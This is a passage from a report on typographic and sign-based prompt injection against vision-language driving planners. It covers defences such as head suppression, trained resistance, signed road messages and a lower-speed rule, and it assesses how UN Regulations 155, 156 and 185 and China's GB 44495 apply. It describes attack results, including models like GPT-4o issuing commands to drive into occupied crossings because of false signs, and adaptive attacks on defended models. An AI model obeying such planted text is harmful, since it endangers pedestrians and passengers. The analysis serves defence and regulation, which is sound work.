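A score near 1 means the head relies mostly on lettering. By default, the method suppresses heads that score more than one standard deviation above the average for their layer. Finding these heads takes less than a minute on one processor, and suppressing them adds almost no delay.

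Across five versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, the defence raised average accuracy on objects with misleading sticky notes from 51% to 79%. Average accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 81.5% to 81.0%, though a model can classify those without reading any text.

The gains almost disappeared in complete VLMs. Across seven current models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma3 families, accuracy under attack rose by 0.01 to 1.73 percentage points, and accuracy on clean images changed by −0.3 to +0.6 points. These models resemble a language-conditioned planner more closely than CLIP does, because they feed the vision encoder's output into a language model.

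One explanation is that the language model, more than the encoder, determines how much weight text gets. In *Read or Ignore?*, Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this by training different parts of Qwen2.5-VL to resist misleading words. Training only the vision encoder lowered accuracy under attack from 66% to 62%, while training only the language model raised it to 98.5%. Liu and colleagues' method may also fit these VLMs less well, because many lack the summary token it relies on in CLIP.

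Neither the July study nor the August one included a driving test or an adaptive attacker. *Not What You Asked For*, the paper on household robots, notes that two earlier defences of this type, Defense-Prefix and Dyslexify, reduce errors in CLIP without eliminating them.

### Training a model to read without obeying

If the problem lies in the language model, the obvious remedy is to train it, provided that it does not learn to ignore all text. Waseda and several co-authors work at Turing, a Japanese self-driving car company. Their benchmark has two questions for each photograph, one about an object and one that requires reading. The researchers then add misleading words to the same photograph. The table gives their results for Qwen3-VL-8B as percentages of correct answers.

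| Defence | Object question, misleading text | Reading question, honest text only | Reading question, misleading text nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 84.0 | 78.9 |
| Prompt to reason about the image first | 64.0 | 72.1 | 70.3 |
| Training to ignore text | 98.7 | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Training to read or ignore text | 98.7 | 84.1 | 85.1 |

The last row shows the most encouraging result for any defence tested on scene text. With 16,000 training examples, the model learned to resist misleading words and kept its ability to read. Training it only to ignore text gave the same protection but made it much worse at reading. The loss was even greater for an older model, LLaVA-1.5-13B, whose score on honest text fell from 54.5% to 15.3%.

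Deciding whether to ignore text is easier in the benchmark than in driving, because the benchmark's question indicates whether the text matters. A model can safely ignore a label when asked to name the object in a picture, but has to read it when asked for the brand of a monitor. A planner always has the same question to answer, what the car should do next, and the answer sometimes depends on a sign. The benchmark also used a fixed set of attacks.

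Chen and colleagues tested their training against adaptive attackers. They label each input as trusted or untrusted and train the model to follow instructions only from the trusted part. The training aims for this result:

defended model's response to the task with injected instructions = original model's response to the task without them

To make the training examples hard, a second language model tried up to 240 versions of each injected instruction, and the defended model was trained on the most effective one. The training used only typed instructions, but the protection carried over to images. The defended Qwen3.6-27B never followed instructions that an adaptive attack wrote on document images, even with up to 1,600 attempts. The undefended version followed them in 80% to 100% of cases, depending on the attacker's goal. Accuracy on benign documents fell from 96.0% to 95.2% with the defence.

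The defended model could still use information from untrusted sources. On tasks where the next step depends on retrieved data, such as replacing a pair of shoes if their rating is too low, it succeeded 71.7% of the time, the same as before the defence was added. So a model can learn, at least in office and shopping tasks, to use the information in a document without following instructions in it.

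Text on a street does not come labelled as trusted or untrusted. A carmaker could mark the whole camera image as untrusted, but the planner might then ignore stop signs. A car needs something closer to a goal that Chen and colleagues call an open problem, which is to follow an instruction in untrusted material only when it is consistent with the trusted task.

More training data might not close this gap. A planner would have to learn to ignore false closure boards and obey true ones. If the boards and their surroundings look the same in both cases, the training examples contradict each other. Training can still help with boards that look out of place.

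One defence in *Repeat-After-Me* told the model to treat the image as data, but this did not solve the problem for all three models either. Many models obey instructions in images less readily than typed ones, which may already provide some protection. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang and Baroian, 2026) used this difference to defend other AI systems by converting untrusted text into images. This consistently lowered attack success across ten models, even against adaptive attackers and human testers. Road signs already reach a car's model as images, so the car gets any such benefit without the conversion. But Zhang and Baroian also found that the difference shrank when they trained models on harmless instructions shown as images. Driving data contains many signs that drivers obeyed, so training on it could have the same effect, although their study did not cover driving.

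### Checking a sign against other evidence

A planner can check a sign against maps, other sensors and earlier frames. Each check can expose some false signs, but published results for written signs are hard to find.

The closest trial tested a detector for phantom objects such as projected images. It was run by Nassi's team, which also made a Tesla stop by showing a false sign on a digital billboard. The detector uses four small neural networks to assess an object's lighting, context, surface and apparent depth, and a fifth to combine their outputs. In the team's tests, it made errors on fewer than 1% of objects. It is a good check that a sign physically exists, but a printed board should pass because it is a real object.

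Checking earlier frames has a similar limitation. Requiring a sign to stay in view would eliminate one that flashes up for a fraction of a second, but not a false board on a post, which would appear in every frame. The requirement also delays the car's response to genuine signs. At 50 km/h, a car that waits one second before accepting a sign travels another 14 metres.

Maps work best for checking permanent signs, such as a new 30 km/h limit that appears on no map. For recent closures, a car would need more current sources, such as a road authority's list or a report from a car that passed a few minutes ago. Cones and barriers are weaker evidence, since an attacker can buy them and a police officer at a recent crash may have only a handheld sign.

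### Signed messages from the road

A cryptographic signature, unlike a photograph, can establish who issued an instruction. The road authority uses a secret key to compute a signature for each message. The car checks the signature with a matching public key, which a trusted body has certified. If anyone changes a word of the message, the check fails. The message also has to state a place and an expiry time, or an attacker could record a genuine closure notice and replay it elsewhere or later.

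Some European road operators already broadcast signed warnings from roadworks, and some Volkswagen models receive them. UN Regulation No. 155 lists checking the authenticity of received messages among its measures. The roadworks broadcasts show that cars can receive and verify such messages outside the laboratory, but they don't test what a planner does when a signed message and a board disagree.

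The difficulty is deciding how a car should treat a board that has no signed message. A car that ignores such boards will drive past genuine closures wherever a transmitter is broken or missing, but a car that obeys them can be fooled by an attacker who puts up an unsigned board. Signatures would stop false boards from working only if every genuine board had one, which is unlikely for years and perhaps impossible in emergencies.

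### Whether cars must listen to strangers

Burbano and colleagues make a broader version of this objection. They argue that authentication suits a closed group, such as a household whose smart speaker accepts commands only from its members, but a car on a public street has to pay attention to strangers, such as a road worker with a sign. Filtering out text also fails, because it removes the ability that justified installing a VLM. They conclude that the vehicle has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its own state, surroundings and task.

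Burbano and colleagues are right that cars have to heed strangers, but not every instruction from a stranger needs the same trust. Many signs call for restraint, such as stopping or staying out of a lane, and obeying one by mistake usually causes a delay. Other signs permit something the car would otherwise avoid, and obeying one of those by mistake can kill someone. One reply is therefore to let unverified text make a car more cautious but not less cautious.

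For speed, the rule is easy to write down:

permitted speed = the lower of (speed planned with the text visible, speed planned with the text masked)

The car would plan twice, once from the full image and once from a copy without the writing. Masking does much less harm this way than on its own, because one of the two plans still uses the text. Planning twice requires extra computing, and it doesn't protect against text that the masking misses. Permanent signs that match the map and signed messages could count as verified. The rule is a crude form of the judgement that Burbano and colleagues call for, but engineers can build and test it. No published driving trial has tested it yet, so the cases below rest on reasoning and on numbers from other experiments.

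At an occupied crossing with a false "proceed" sign, the planner stops for the people when the text is masked but may decide to go when the text is visible. The rule picks the lower speed, so the car stops. The car moves only if both plans have it moving, so an added sign cannot make it more likely to move than it would be without the sign. In CHAI's robotic-car test, where the right answer was always to stop, the rule would limit the chance of moving to about 4% for GPT-4o, instead of 88% to 93%. The limit for InternVL would be 17%, because that model often moved even without a sign, and the rule cannot correct such mistakes.

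The same rule would also stop the car from obeying a genuine "proceed" sign. If a road worker uses a board to wave traffic past a red light, the car would wait until someone with authority released it, such as the driver, a remote operator or, through a signed message, the road authority. The objection from Burbano and colleagues still applies here, because a robotaxi that waits at every hand-controlled junction would soon block the road.

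A true diversion sign forbids one route and permits another. Obeying the closure adds caution, so the car can accept it at once and stay out of the roadworks. Waymo cars have repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes, which shows why a car should accept a closure on little evidence. If the diversion follows ordinary streets, the car can take it without special permission, since the navigation system would allow those streets anyway.

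Some genuine diversion signs send traffic across a solid line or into the oncoming lane. The car would not normally do either, so it has to stop and wait for authorisation.

A lower speed is usually more cautious than a higher one, but diversions can't always be ranked this way, because a left turn is neither more nor less cautious than driving straight on. Someone with a false diversion sign could therefore still send a car down a legal street of their choosing. A maker would need to limit detours separately, perhaps by having the car ask the passenger or a remote operator to confirm any that add more than a few minutes.

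The rule offers no protection against a false "stop" sign that blocks a road, because stopping counts as the cautious choice. On a quiet street, the harm is mostly delay, which a traffic cone can already cause. But a sign may be easier to leave in place, and it could stop every passing car that runs the same software.

A sudden stop on a fast road is dangerous in itself. A maker could reduce this risk by allowing text alone to cause only gentle braking and reserving hard braking for obstacles that the sensors detect. A car travelling at 50 km/h that slows by 2 metres per second every second needs 48 metres and about 7 seconds to stop, which gives a following driver far more time to react than an emergency stop of 14 metres. However, the car might not stop in time for a genuine sign that it first sees at close range. Even a gentle stop in a freeway lane can cause a crash, so the cautious response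 there may be to slow down and leave the road.

After stopping, the car needs a way to move on. A stop sign requires it only to stop and give way, so it can continue when the junction is clear. A board that closes the road sets no condition for continuing. The car could turn around or ask a remote operator, who would see the same photograph but could telephone the road authority.

### Safety layers in production systems

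Any limit on how text can affect the car's driving has to sit outside the model that reads the text, or the same false sign could weaken both the model and the limit. Several companies say their cars have a separate layer that could enforce such a limit, though some have published more about it than others.

Mobileye has given outsiders the most to check. In 2017 its researchers published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for driving decisions. For a stationary vehicle ahead, the required distance is

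safe distance = v × t + ½ × a × t² + (v + a × t)² ÷ (2 × b)

where v is the car's speed, t its response time, a the most it might accelerate during that time, and b the braking it can be relied on to achieve. With a speed of 50 km/h, a response time of half a second, possible acceleration of 2 metres per second squared and braking of 4, the distance is about 35 metres. The formula contains nothing about signs, so no wording can shorten it. A published formula does not show, however, that a particular car always detects the vehicle ahead or applies the rule to every command.

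Waymo describes the kinds of check its layer makes, but not how often the layer corrects a planner that a sign has misled. Nvidia's January 2026 launch material for its software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA describes a learned driving system with a rule-based one running alongside it for redundancy, but includes no results for misleading signs. The architecture of both systems makes protection against environmental text a reasonable inference, but the companies have not demonstrated it in public.

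Layers that check plans against rules are best suited to catching the effects of false "proceed" signs, because a false stop or detour may break no rule. To catch those, a layer would need to detect that unverified text had caused the manoeuvre, for example by comparing the plans made with and without the text.

How much a layer helps depends on the commands it misses:

rate of dangerous movements = rate at which signs cause dangerous commands × share of those commands that the layer lets through

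If false signs produced a dangerous command in 80% of encounters and the layer let through 1% of those commands, 0.8% of encounters would still end in a dangerous movement. If the layer let through 20%, the figure would be 16%. The CHAI experiments estimate how often false signs produce dangerous commands in general-purpose models, but none of these companies' public descriptions includes a measurement of how many such commands the layer lets through.

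## What vehicle cybersecurity rules cover

Carmakers could measure how many dangerous commands their safety layers let through, but an authority can count on seeing the results only if a rule requires carmakers to produce them. UN Regulation No. 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, is the obvious candidate for such a rule. New vehicle types in the European Union have needed approval under it since July 2022, and all new vehicles since July 2024. *Connected and Exposed* (Hegyi and Erdődi, 2025), which reviews 16 standards and regulations, notes that the US regulator's cybersecurity guidelines for carmakers are voluntary.

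Regulation No. 155 is better read as requiring manufacturers to assess the risk from false written signs, although it does not mention road signs and most of its examples involve hackers. Such a requirement would be hard to enforce, because manufacturers rate the risk themselves and the defences listed for the most relevant threats do not suit painted signs.

### The certificate and the vehicle approval

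UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the current consolidated text, first requires a carmaker to get a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, the processes it uses to find, rate and treat cyber risks. The certificate lasts at most three years, and the system must cover cars already on the road as well as those in development. The carmaker then applies for approval of each vehicle type, and the authority or its technical service examines that design.

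The assessors check documents, including the maker's risk assessment, test results and description of its defences. They also test a vehicle to verify that it has those defences. Paragraph 5.1.2 allows them to test a sample, with a focus on risks that the assessment rates as high, so the maker's own ratings strongly influence what they test.

Under paragraph 5.1.3, the authority must refuse approval if the maker did not carry out an exhaustive risk assessment, protect the vehicle against the risks it identified, secure any part of the vehicle set aside for aftermarket software, or test its defences sufficiently. The authority must also refuse if it receives too little information to judge. The maker and its suppliers must provide enough information for the checks, in confidence, even if it includes trade secrets.

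Only vehicle makers can obtain this approval, according to the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. A carmaker that buys its planner from another company is therefore responsible for finding out what risks come with it.

After approval, paragraph 7.4.1 requires the maker to report at least once a year on what its monitoring has found, including new attacks, and to confirm that its defences still work. The authority can order a remedy or withdraw the certificate. These reports could reveal incidents with false signs, but only if the maker classes them as cyberattacks rather than ordinary driving errors.

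Italy has published its assessment procedure in the Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2022). Assessors score each of eight requirements for the vehicle type as 2, 1 or 0. To pass, a maker needs an average of at least 1.7 and no zeros, which means at least 14 of 16 points if all eight requirements apply. A maker could score only 1 for its risk assessment and still pass.

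The Italian procedure allows at most three days for reviewing the documents, three for the on-site assessment and two for repeating tests. Two days would hardly be enough to test a planner with false signs at different distances and angles, by day and by night, so the technical service would have to rely mainly on the maker's own tests.

### The case against coverage

Paragraph 2.2 defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". On the strictest reading, this excludes a false board, because the board does not damage or alter any component. The camera records the board accurately, and the computer runs the software its maker installed. A car that obeys the board would therefore have a driving fault, which the safety rules cover.

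Annex 5, the regulation's list of threats and defences, supports that view. It groups the threats into seven categories: back-end servers, communication channels, software updates, human mistakes that help an attacker, external connections, the vehicle's data and code, and weaknesses left unprotected. The examples include stolen encryption keys, infected USB sticks and malicious messages on the car's internal network, but none mentions a camera or a road sign.

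Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues argue in *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* that Regulation No. 155 does not consider AI-related aspects. They work for the parts supplier ZF, the testing company TÜViT and the BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity office. In slides from 2023, the BSI similarly described important automotive regulations as largely lacking AI-specific features, and gave projected phantom objects as an example of the weaknesses of automated driving.

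The regulation has no requirements written for AI, but its general duty to manage risk can apply to technologies it does not name. Alagarswamy and colleagues wanted more specific rules and proposed 50 audit requirements. One requires a system's error to stay within an allowed worst-case limit, both in bad weather and under attacks designed to mislead it. They tried three of the requirements on a traffic sign recognition system.

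There is also a practical objection to coverage. If every object that misleads a car counts as a cyber threat, the category might include the stop-sign T-shirt in Arizona and the cones that activists put on robotaxis, and cybersecurity assessors would have to deal with much of ordinary road safety. One way to limit the category is to include only cases where someone exploits a weakness in the software. This would exclude a cone on the bonnet, which would stop even a well-designed robotaxi. It would include a board that sends a car into an occupied crossing, because the board works only if the planner gives a stranger's words too much weight.

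### The case for coverage

The regulation's other definitions are much broader than paragraph 2.2. A threat is a "potential cause of an unwanted incident" that may harm a system, an organisation or a person. A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat can exploit. A false board fits the first definition, and a planner's susceptibility to it fits the second. Even paragraph 2.2 covers the protection of vehicles "and their functions", and driving is the main function of an automated vehicle.

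The most direct support comes from paragraph 7.3.3, which requires the maker to consider every threat in Annex 5 "as well as any other relevant risk". The annex describes its list as a baseline, and the first attack impact it lists is an effect on the safe operation of the vehicle.

A workshop for countries that apply UN vehicle rules concluded that the regulation worked mainly through the risk assessment and that Annex 5 should not become the checklist, according to the record on GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* page. The UN working party on automated and connected vehicles (GRVA) noted these conclusions in September 2022. However, under Italy's procedure, dated two months earlier, technical services pay particular attention to Annex 5 when choosing which tests to repeat.

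Four entries in the annex could also cover a false board, depending on how broadly an assessor reads them.

| Entry | Threat | How a false board might fit | Listed defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | Spoofing messages by impersonation, such as messages between vehicles or satellite positioning messages | The board imitates a highway authority | Verify the authenticity and integrity of messages |
| 6.1 | Accepting information from an unreliable or untrusted source | The car acts on a stranger's words | Verify the authenticity and integrity of messages |
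| 16.3 | Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | The board changes what the camera records | Security controls on systems with remote access |
| 32.1 | Manipulating the information a sensor collects | The board puts false information in front of the camera | Prevent and detect unauthorised access |

The wording of entry 6.1 fits best, but the entry is in the group on communication channels, alongside intercepted and replayed network messages. Entry 16.3 is ambiguous because "short range wireless" may describe the sensors as well as the systems, a reading that would exclude cameras.

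Entry 32.1 is the most useful for deciding what the regulation means by a threat to a component. Its example is someone using a magnet to tamper with a gearbox sensor that measures magnetic fields. The sensor still works correctly, because it reports a field that is really there. If that counts as an attack, showing a camera a false board can also count as one, even though the camera is working correctly.

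The comparison is imperfect because placing the magnet requires reaching the gearbox, while a person with a board never touches the car. The entry also comes under physical manipulation of the vehicle's systems. But the magnet example shows that an attacker can threaten an electronic component without changing it, which answers the main objection based on paragraph 2.2.

Cybersecurity officials and researchers also use the word "attack" in this broader sense. BSI's *Automated driving as an AI application area* describes showing traffic signs on buildings or electronic billboards as an attack on the vehicle's sensors. Hegyi and Erdődi class the McAfee test, in which an altered speed limit sign made a Tesla accelerate, as an attack that exploits sensor data.

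The case for coverage is therefore stronger, but an authority would still have difficulty refusing approval over false signs. Paragraph 5.1.3 expressly treats omitting a threat in Annex 5 as a failure. For any other threat, the authority would have to argue that the assessment was not exhaustive without it. A maker could avoid that argument by adding false signs to its assessment and rating the risk as negligible, and assessors would then have to challenge the rating.

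### Authenticating a painted board

The listed defence against both impersonated messages and untrusted sources is to verify that a message is authentic and intact. That works for signed digital messages, but a painted board has no signature to check, whether or not it is genuine. A car that applied this defence strictly would therefore reject every board. Sending a signed road message alongside a board would authenticate the message but not the board.

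Under paragraph 7.3.4, if a listed defence is irrelevant or insufficient, the carmaker must use another appropriate one. According to the Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili, the carmaker can justify its alternative with a risk assessment showing that it is suitable, which allows for new techniques.

Annex 5 suggests that makers could counter manipulation of sensor data by correlating data from different sources. The suggestion appears in a note beside entries on blocked monitoring messages and falsified driving data, such as mileage. It suits false signs better, since a car can compare a sign's words with its map and other sensors. The BSI likewise wants AI systems to use contextual information against projected signs. But the annex presents correlation only as something that "could" help, and such checks work poorly for recent closures.

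SAE International, an engineering standards body, objected when the annex listed messages from positioning satellites as an example beside the authentication requirement. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023) records that SAE's expert told GRVA in January 2023 that the example should wait until makers had widely deployed the technology. The UK's expert replied that the regulation did not mandate any technology. SAE's expert agreed, but said that an example could become a requirement in practice, and that this had already happened to one supplier.

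The UN's vehicle forum then voted 35 to none to reword the explanations and examples for spoofing, with effect from January 2024 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The current text still lists satellite messages beside the authentication requirement. A supplier had to deal with a defence that was not yet available for satellite signals. If examples influence assessors this much, the absence of a camera example probably does too, and assessors may never ask a vehicle maker about written signs.

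### What the official guidance adds

The UN publishes an interpretation document to help authorities apply the regulation consistently, and Italy's procedure restates the 2022 version clause by clause. The commentary on vehicle requirements does not mention cameras or road signs, but it describes critical elements as including those that contribute to vehicle safety, which would naturally include a planner.

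Under the guidance, a maker should also update its risk assessment when new threat information appears, and conferences are among the suggested sources. Burbano and colleagues presented their work on readable signs at a conference, so a maker with a language-conditioned planner would need a good reason to leave such signs out of its assessment.

GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023) lists a later amendment on recognising management-system certificates from other countries, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2024) lists one on extending the rules to motorcycles and similar vehicles. According to summaries on GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the UN's cybersecurity group discussed vehicles built in several stages, approval of separate components, and software identification numbers in spring 2026. None of these proposals addresses false information in a camera image.

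A 2026 proposal from the UK offers a precedent for extending Annex 5. The UK wants the annex to cover the risk that hackers attack the operator of an automated vehicle service and send unauthorised requests to its cars. It argues that the regulation deals with risks from suppliers but does not define how manufacturers should manage risks from organisations that use their vehicles. An entry on false information in the environment could fill a similar gap.

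In January 2025, the BSI sent the same UN working party guidelines on deriving AI security requirements for vehicles and testing them in practice (GlobalAutoRegs, *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements*, 2025). The guidelines come from one national office and do not bind other authorities. The EU's AI Act may eventually lead to specific rules for AI in vehicles, but the law firm Taylor Wessing reported in February 2026 that none were available yet.

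A single authority could add false signs to its own assessment criteria without waiting for an amendment. Each authority has to tell the others what methods and minimum performance levels it uses, and the others can comment. If they cannot resolve a disagreement, GRVA has to agree on a common interpretation, which all of them must then follow.

### Rating a false board at a crossing

Many makers assess cyber risks with ISO/SAE 21434, an international engineering standard. Under the UN guidance, they can use it as a basis for evidence but don't have to. In the standard's procedure, called threat analysis and risk assessment, the assessor identifies what could go wrong and how an attacker could cause it, then rates the harm and how feasible the attack is. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) notes that the standard does not prescribe specific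 methods for the analysis, so two competent teams can reach different ratings.

When a car approaches a crossing with people on it, for example, the function to protect is the planner's decision to stop. The harmful event is a collision with a pedestrian, and the attack is a false board that leads the planner to continue. The attack succeeds only if a stranger puts the board in view, the planner acts on it, and the safety layer lets the command through.

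*Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) describes how to combine the ratings and divides impact into safety, financial, operational and privacy effects. In this example, safety matters most because a collision could kill someone, so the impact is "serious", the highest rating. A recall might also be expensive, and the car might block the road, but privacy is hardly affected.

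The standard uses five factors to assess feasibility. The table applies them to an improvised board and to a sign that an attacker has prepared by testing it on AI models.

| Factor | Improvised board | Prepared sign |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Minutes | Longer, because of the testing |
| Expertise | None | Enough to run tests on AI models |
| Knowledge of the planner | None | None in the study by Ling's team, the maker's standing instructions in CHAI |
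| Opportunity | Any public crossing, within a limited range of distances and angles | The same |
| Equipment | A board and a pen | A computer and a printer |

For the combinations in this example, the risk scale amounts to:

risk level = 5 − steps of impact below "serious" − steps of feasibility below "high"

The ratings below "serious" are "major" and "moderate", and those below "high" are "medium" and "low". An attack with an improvised board is easy on every factor, so its feasibility is high and its risk level is 5. A prepared sign might have medium feasibility, which gives a level of 4. If the assessor thinks an attacker would need expert help and confidential details of the planner, feasibility falls to low and the level to 3.

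These numbers are less precise than they look, because the five factors measure how much effort an attack takes, not how often it works. In most hacking, an attacker who has put in the effort, for example by obtaining the right key, can usually get in. An improvised board takes almost no effort, but the plain signs in two CHAI examples failed, so the board's risk level of 5 may be too high.

A low success rate can still matter because one board can reach many cars. If a false board causes a dangerous command in 2% of encounters, and 200 cars with the same planner pass it each day while people are crossing, it would cause an average of four dangerous commands a day. None of the five feasibility factors includes the number of cars that pass.

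The success rate for a real car is also unknown. An assessor would probably be wrong to assume either zero or CHAI's 82%, which comes from a general-purpose model.

The risk rating also depends on how well the safety layer works. If the layer reliably stops the car, the main harm may be a delay, and the assessor could lower the impact from serious to moderate. If feasibility is high, that would reduce the risk level from 5 to 3. The lower rating is reasonable if the maker has measured how often the layer catches such commands. If the maker has only assumed that the layer works, the lower rating could still lead the authority to leave false signs out of its sample of tests. Assessors also need to avoid counting the layer twice by lowering both impact and feasibility.

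Risk ratings can also leave out how hard an attack is to detect. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* (2026) argues that two attacks with the same impact and feasibility can receive the same risk value even if the car's monitoring detects one far more often than the other. A monitor that looks for abnormal network messages would probably miss a false board, because the camera sends a normal image.

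A maker could settle much of the rating by testing its own planner and safety layer with false signs.

### When an update replaces the model

Makers can replace a driving model after approval, as XPENG did when it sent its second-generation VLA to customers' cars. UN Regulation No. 156 governs software updates, and the EU applies it through type approval together with Regulation No. 155, as Taylor Wessing notes. Regulation No. 156 requires makers to have a certified management system for updates and to protect updates against tampering. Before releasing an update, the maker must assess whether it affects any approved system or the vehicle's safety, and record the result. If the update changes something the approval depends on, the maker must go back to the authority.

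A genuine update can still make a car easier to mislead, because two models can respond very differently to the same kind of writing, as GPT-4o and GPT-5 did in the tests by Chang and colleagues. A test of how the old model responds to signs is therefore weak evidence of how the new one will respond.

Under paragraph 8.1 of Regulation No. 155, the maker must notify the authority of any modification that affects the vehicle's cybersecurity performance or the documents required for approval. The authority can accept the change or order further tests. This rule works only if the original risk assessment covered false signs. Otherwise, a maker could replace the whole planner, leave the network and encryption unchanged, and conclude that nothing relevant to cybersecurity had changed.

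A proposal from May 2026 could make such changes easier to trace. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, makers would have to tell technical services which hardware and software affect performance, and approval forms would include software identification numbers. An authority could then use those numbers to link a test result to the version of the model that produced it. The proposal would not by itself require the maker to repeat the test for a new version.

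### China's GB 44495

China has its own mandatory standard, GB 44495-2024, which has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. A carmaker that sells both in China and in markets that apply the UN rules has to meet both sets of requirements. Audi (2025) reports that SNCH, Luxembourg's certification body, first certified its management system for the UN rules in 2021, and that the China Quality Certification Centre certified it for China in 2024.

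The Chinese standard combines requirements for the management system with technical requirements and tests for the vehicle. The technical requirements cover external connections, communications, software updates and data, which are close to the subjects of Annex 5. None of these obviously covers words that a camera reads from a board, so there is little reason to expect the standard to go further than Regulation No. 155 on sensor input. Its more detailed tests may, however, be stricter on conventional hacking.

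XPENG plans deliveries in Europe, where a Chinese cybersecurity certificate would not show the authorities that anyone had tested the planner with false signs. The authorities would have to ask for that evidence separately.

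## What automated-driving safety rules and standards ask for

Cybersecurity rules are hard to apply to false boards because nobody breaks into the car. Safety rules should avoid this problem because they govern how a car drives, whatever the cause. If a false board caused a car to drive into an occupied crossing, its maker could not excuse this by showing that nobody had hacked the car.

The safety rules also encourage makers to build cars that read, because they require an automated car to respond to traffic signs, obey traffic law and follow instructions from police officers. They give makers much less direction on handling signs that have no authority, so each maker largely decides whether to include them in its tests.

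### A regulation that is not yet in force

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum, WP.29, adopted two parallel texts on automated driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a wider group that includes the United States and China. Both cover systems that perform the whole driving task within an operational design domain, the conditions they are designed for. Nobody in the car has to supervise such a system while it is on, although some systems can ask a person to take over.

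Despite the June vote, Regulation No. 185 is legally still a draft in early December 2026, and no authority can grant an approval under it. Under the 1958 Agreement, the treaty behind UN type approvals, countries have six months to object after the UN notifies them of the text. The notice (United Nations, 2026) is dated 30 July 2026, so the period runs until 30 January 2027. If more than one-fifth of the countries object, the regulation fails. Otherwise it enters into force when the period ends, except in countries that have objected or have said they will not apply it yet.

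The UN regulation looks unlikely to fail. Autonomous Vehicle International lists the EU, Japan and the UK, which all apply the 1958 Agreement, among the markets that have endorsed the rules. In *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Inside Global Tech expected the EU to add the regulation to its own approval system shortly after the vote.

The global technical regulation doesn't bind carmakers directly. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country in the separate 1998 Agreement should start a process to incorporate some or all of the text into its own rules. A country that decides it cannot do so explains why in writing.

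### A safety case instead of a fixed test

Many vehicle rules set a test and a pass mark. These two texts rely more on the manufacturer's management system, its safety case and monitoring after sale. Japan's representative explained this to WP.29 in March, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

The safety management system is the set of processes a maker uses to find and control hazards throughout a vehicle's life. The safety case is the argument, with evidence for each claim, that the result is safe enough. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the framework sets no single performance figure, which leaves countries some freedom in applying it.

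According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the evidence must come from virtual, track and road tests. A simulator can test a planner against thousands of boards with misleading text, in different places and lighting. Track tests can then show whether a real camera and real brakes give the same result. Road tests can safely show only how the car handles genuine signs, because a misleading board on a public road could also mislead other drivers.

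Makers must also show that their virtual tests are credible, as UN News (2026) reports. This matters for text because a simulator that draws letters more sharply than the car's camera would record them could make a sign seem readable from farther away than it is. Simple graphics could also exaggerate the influence of words, a concern that already applies to the simulator results from Nguyen's team.

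Inside Global Tech expects regulators to audit whether the maker's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. A maker would have a weak argument that false written signs are unforeseeable, given the Arizona T-shirt, the home-made sign in San Francisco and the published experiments, even though nobody has documented an attack with such a sign in traffic.

Even so, a maker could produce a set of test scenarios that looks complete but includes no false signs. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a European Commission proposal under which assessors could judge coverage by operating environment, the car's driving skills, type of scenario and compliance with the rules of the road. A test with a genuine "road closed" board could count towards all four, but it wouldn't show how the car responds to a fake one.

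### What the driving requirements imply

The January 2026 draft of the global regulation set a general standard of driving "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver", as quoted by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US trade group for carmakers. The draft also required that the system cause no collisions and comply with traffic rules. Sidley also quotes a duty to detect and respond to objects and events relevant to the driving task. The draft UN regulation also dealt with unreasonable disruption of traffic.

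None of these requirements depends on whether a false sign counts as a cyberattack. The table applies them to three false boards.

| Requirement | "Proceed" at an occupied crossing | "Stop" on an open road | Diversion along ordinary streets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause no collisions | Breach if the car hits someone | Possible breach if a sudden stop causes a crash | Probably no breach |
| Obey traffic rules | Breach if the car fails to give way | Depends on where it stops | No breach if every turn is legal |
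| Avoid unreasonable disruption | Rarely relevant | Likely breach if the car blocks the road | Hard to establish for one car |
| Drive like a competent and careful person | Breach, because such a driver would wait | Depends on how convincing the board is | Depends on how convincing the board is |

The requirements are therefore strictest about the most dangerous boards and much weaker against a false diversion, which could take passengers somewhere they did not want to go without any illegal or dangerous manoeuvre.

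Comparing a planner with a careful driver is useful because it sets an achievable standard. A well-made closure board with cones around it would turn most people back, so it would be unreasonable to fail a car for turning back too. But a careful driver would not drive at pedestrians because of a sheet of paper, and in the CHAI tests GPT-4o gave commands that would have made a car do that. A maker could show the same boards to human drivers in a simulator and compare their decisions with the planner's.

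Such a study would need to report more than the average rate at which drivers and the planner obey false boards. Suppose 5% of drivers and 5% of planner runs obey a false board. If the drivers obey only boards that look official, while the planner obeys crude ones that no person would believe, the two are not equally safe. The planner's mistakes would also recur in every car with the same software.

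The Alliance objects that nobody can yet quantify the standard, and wants measurable criteria for particular scenarios instead. The objection is reasonable for driving in general, but a false board at a crossing is a narrow enough case to measure. A proposal on the guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would let makers choose how to define the careful driver, without presuming that any one method is best, so two makers could use different comparisons for the same board.

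The duty not to cause collisions leaves open what "cause" means when a stranger has put up a sign, and a maker might blame the stranger. SAE proposed guidance on collisions during the maker's road tests or the authority's own checks. The maker would have to analyse the root cause and, if the driving system had played a part, show before approval how the maker had dealt with the factors involved. Showing that somebody else had acted wrongly would not be enough.

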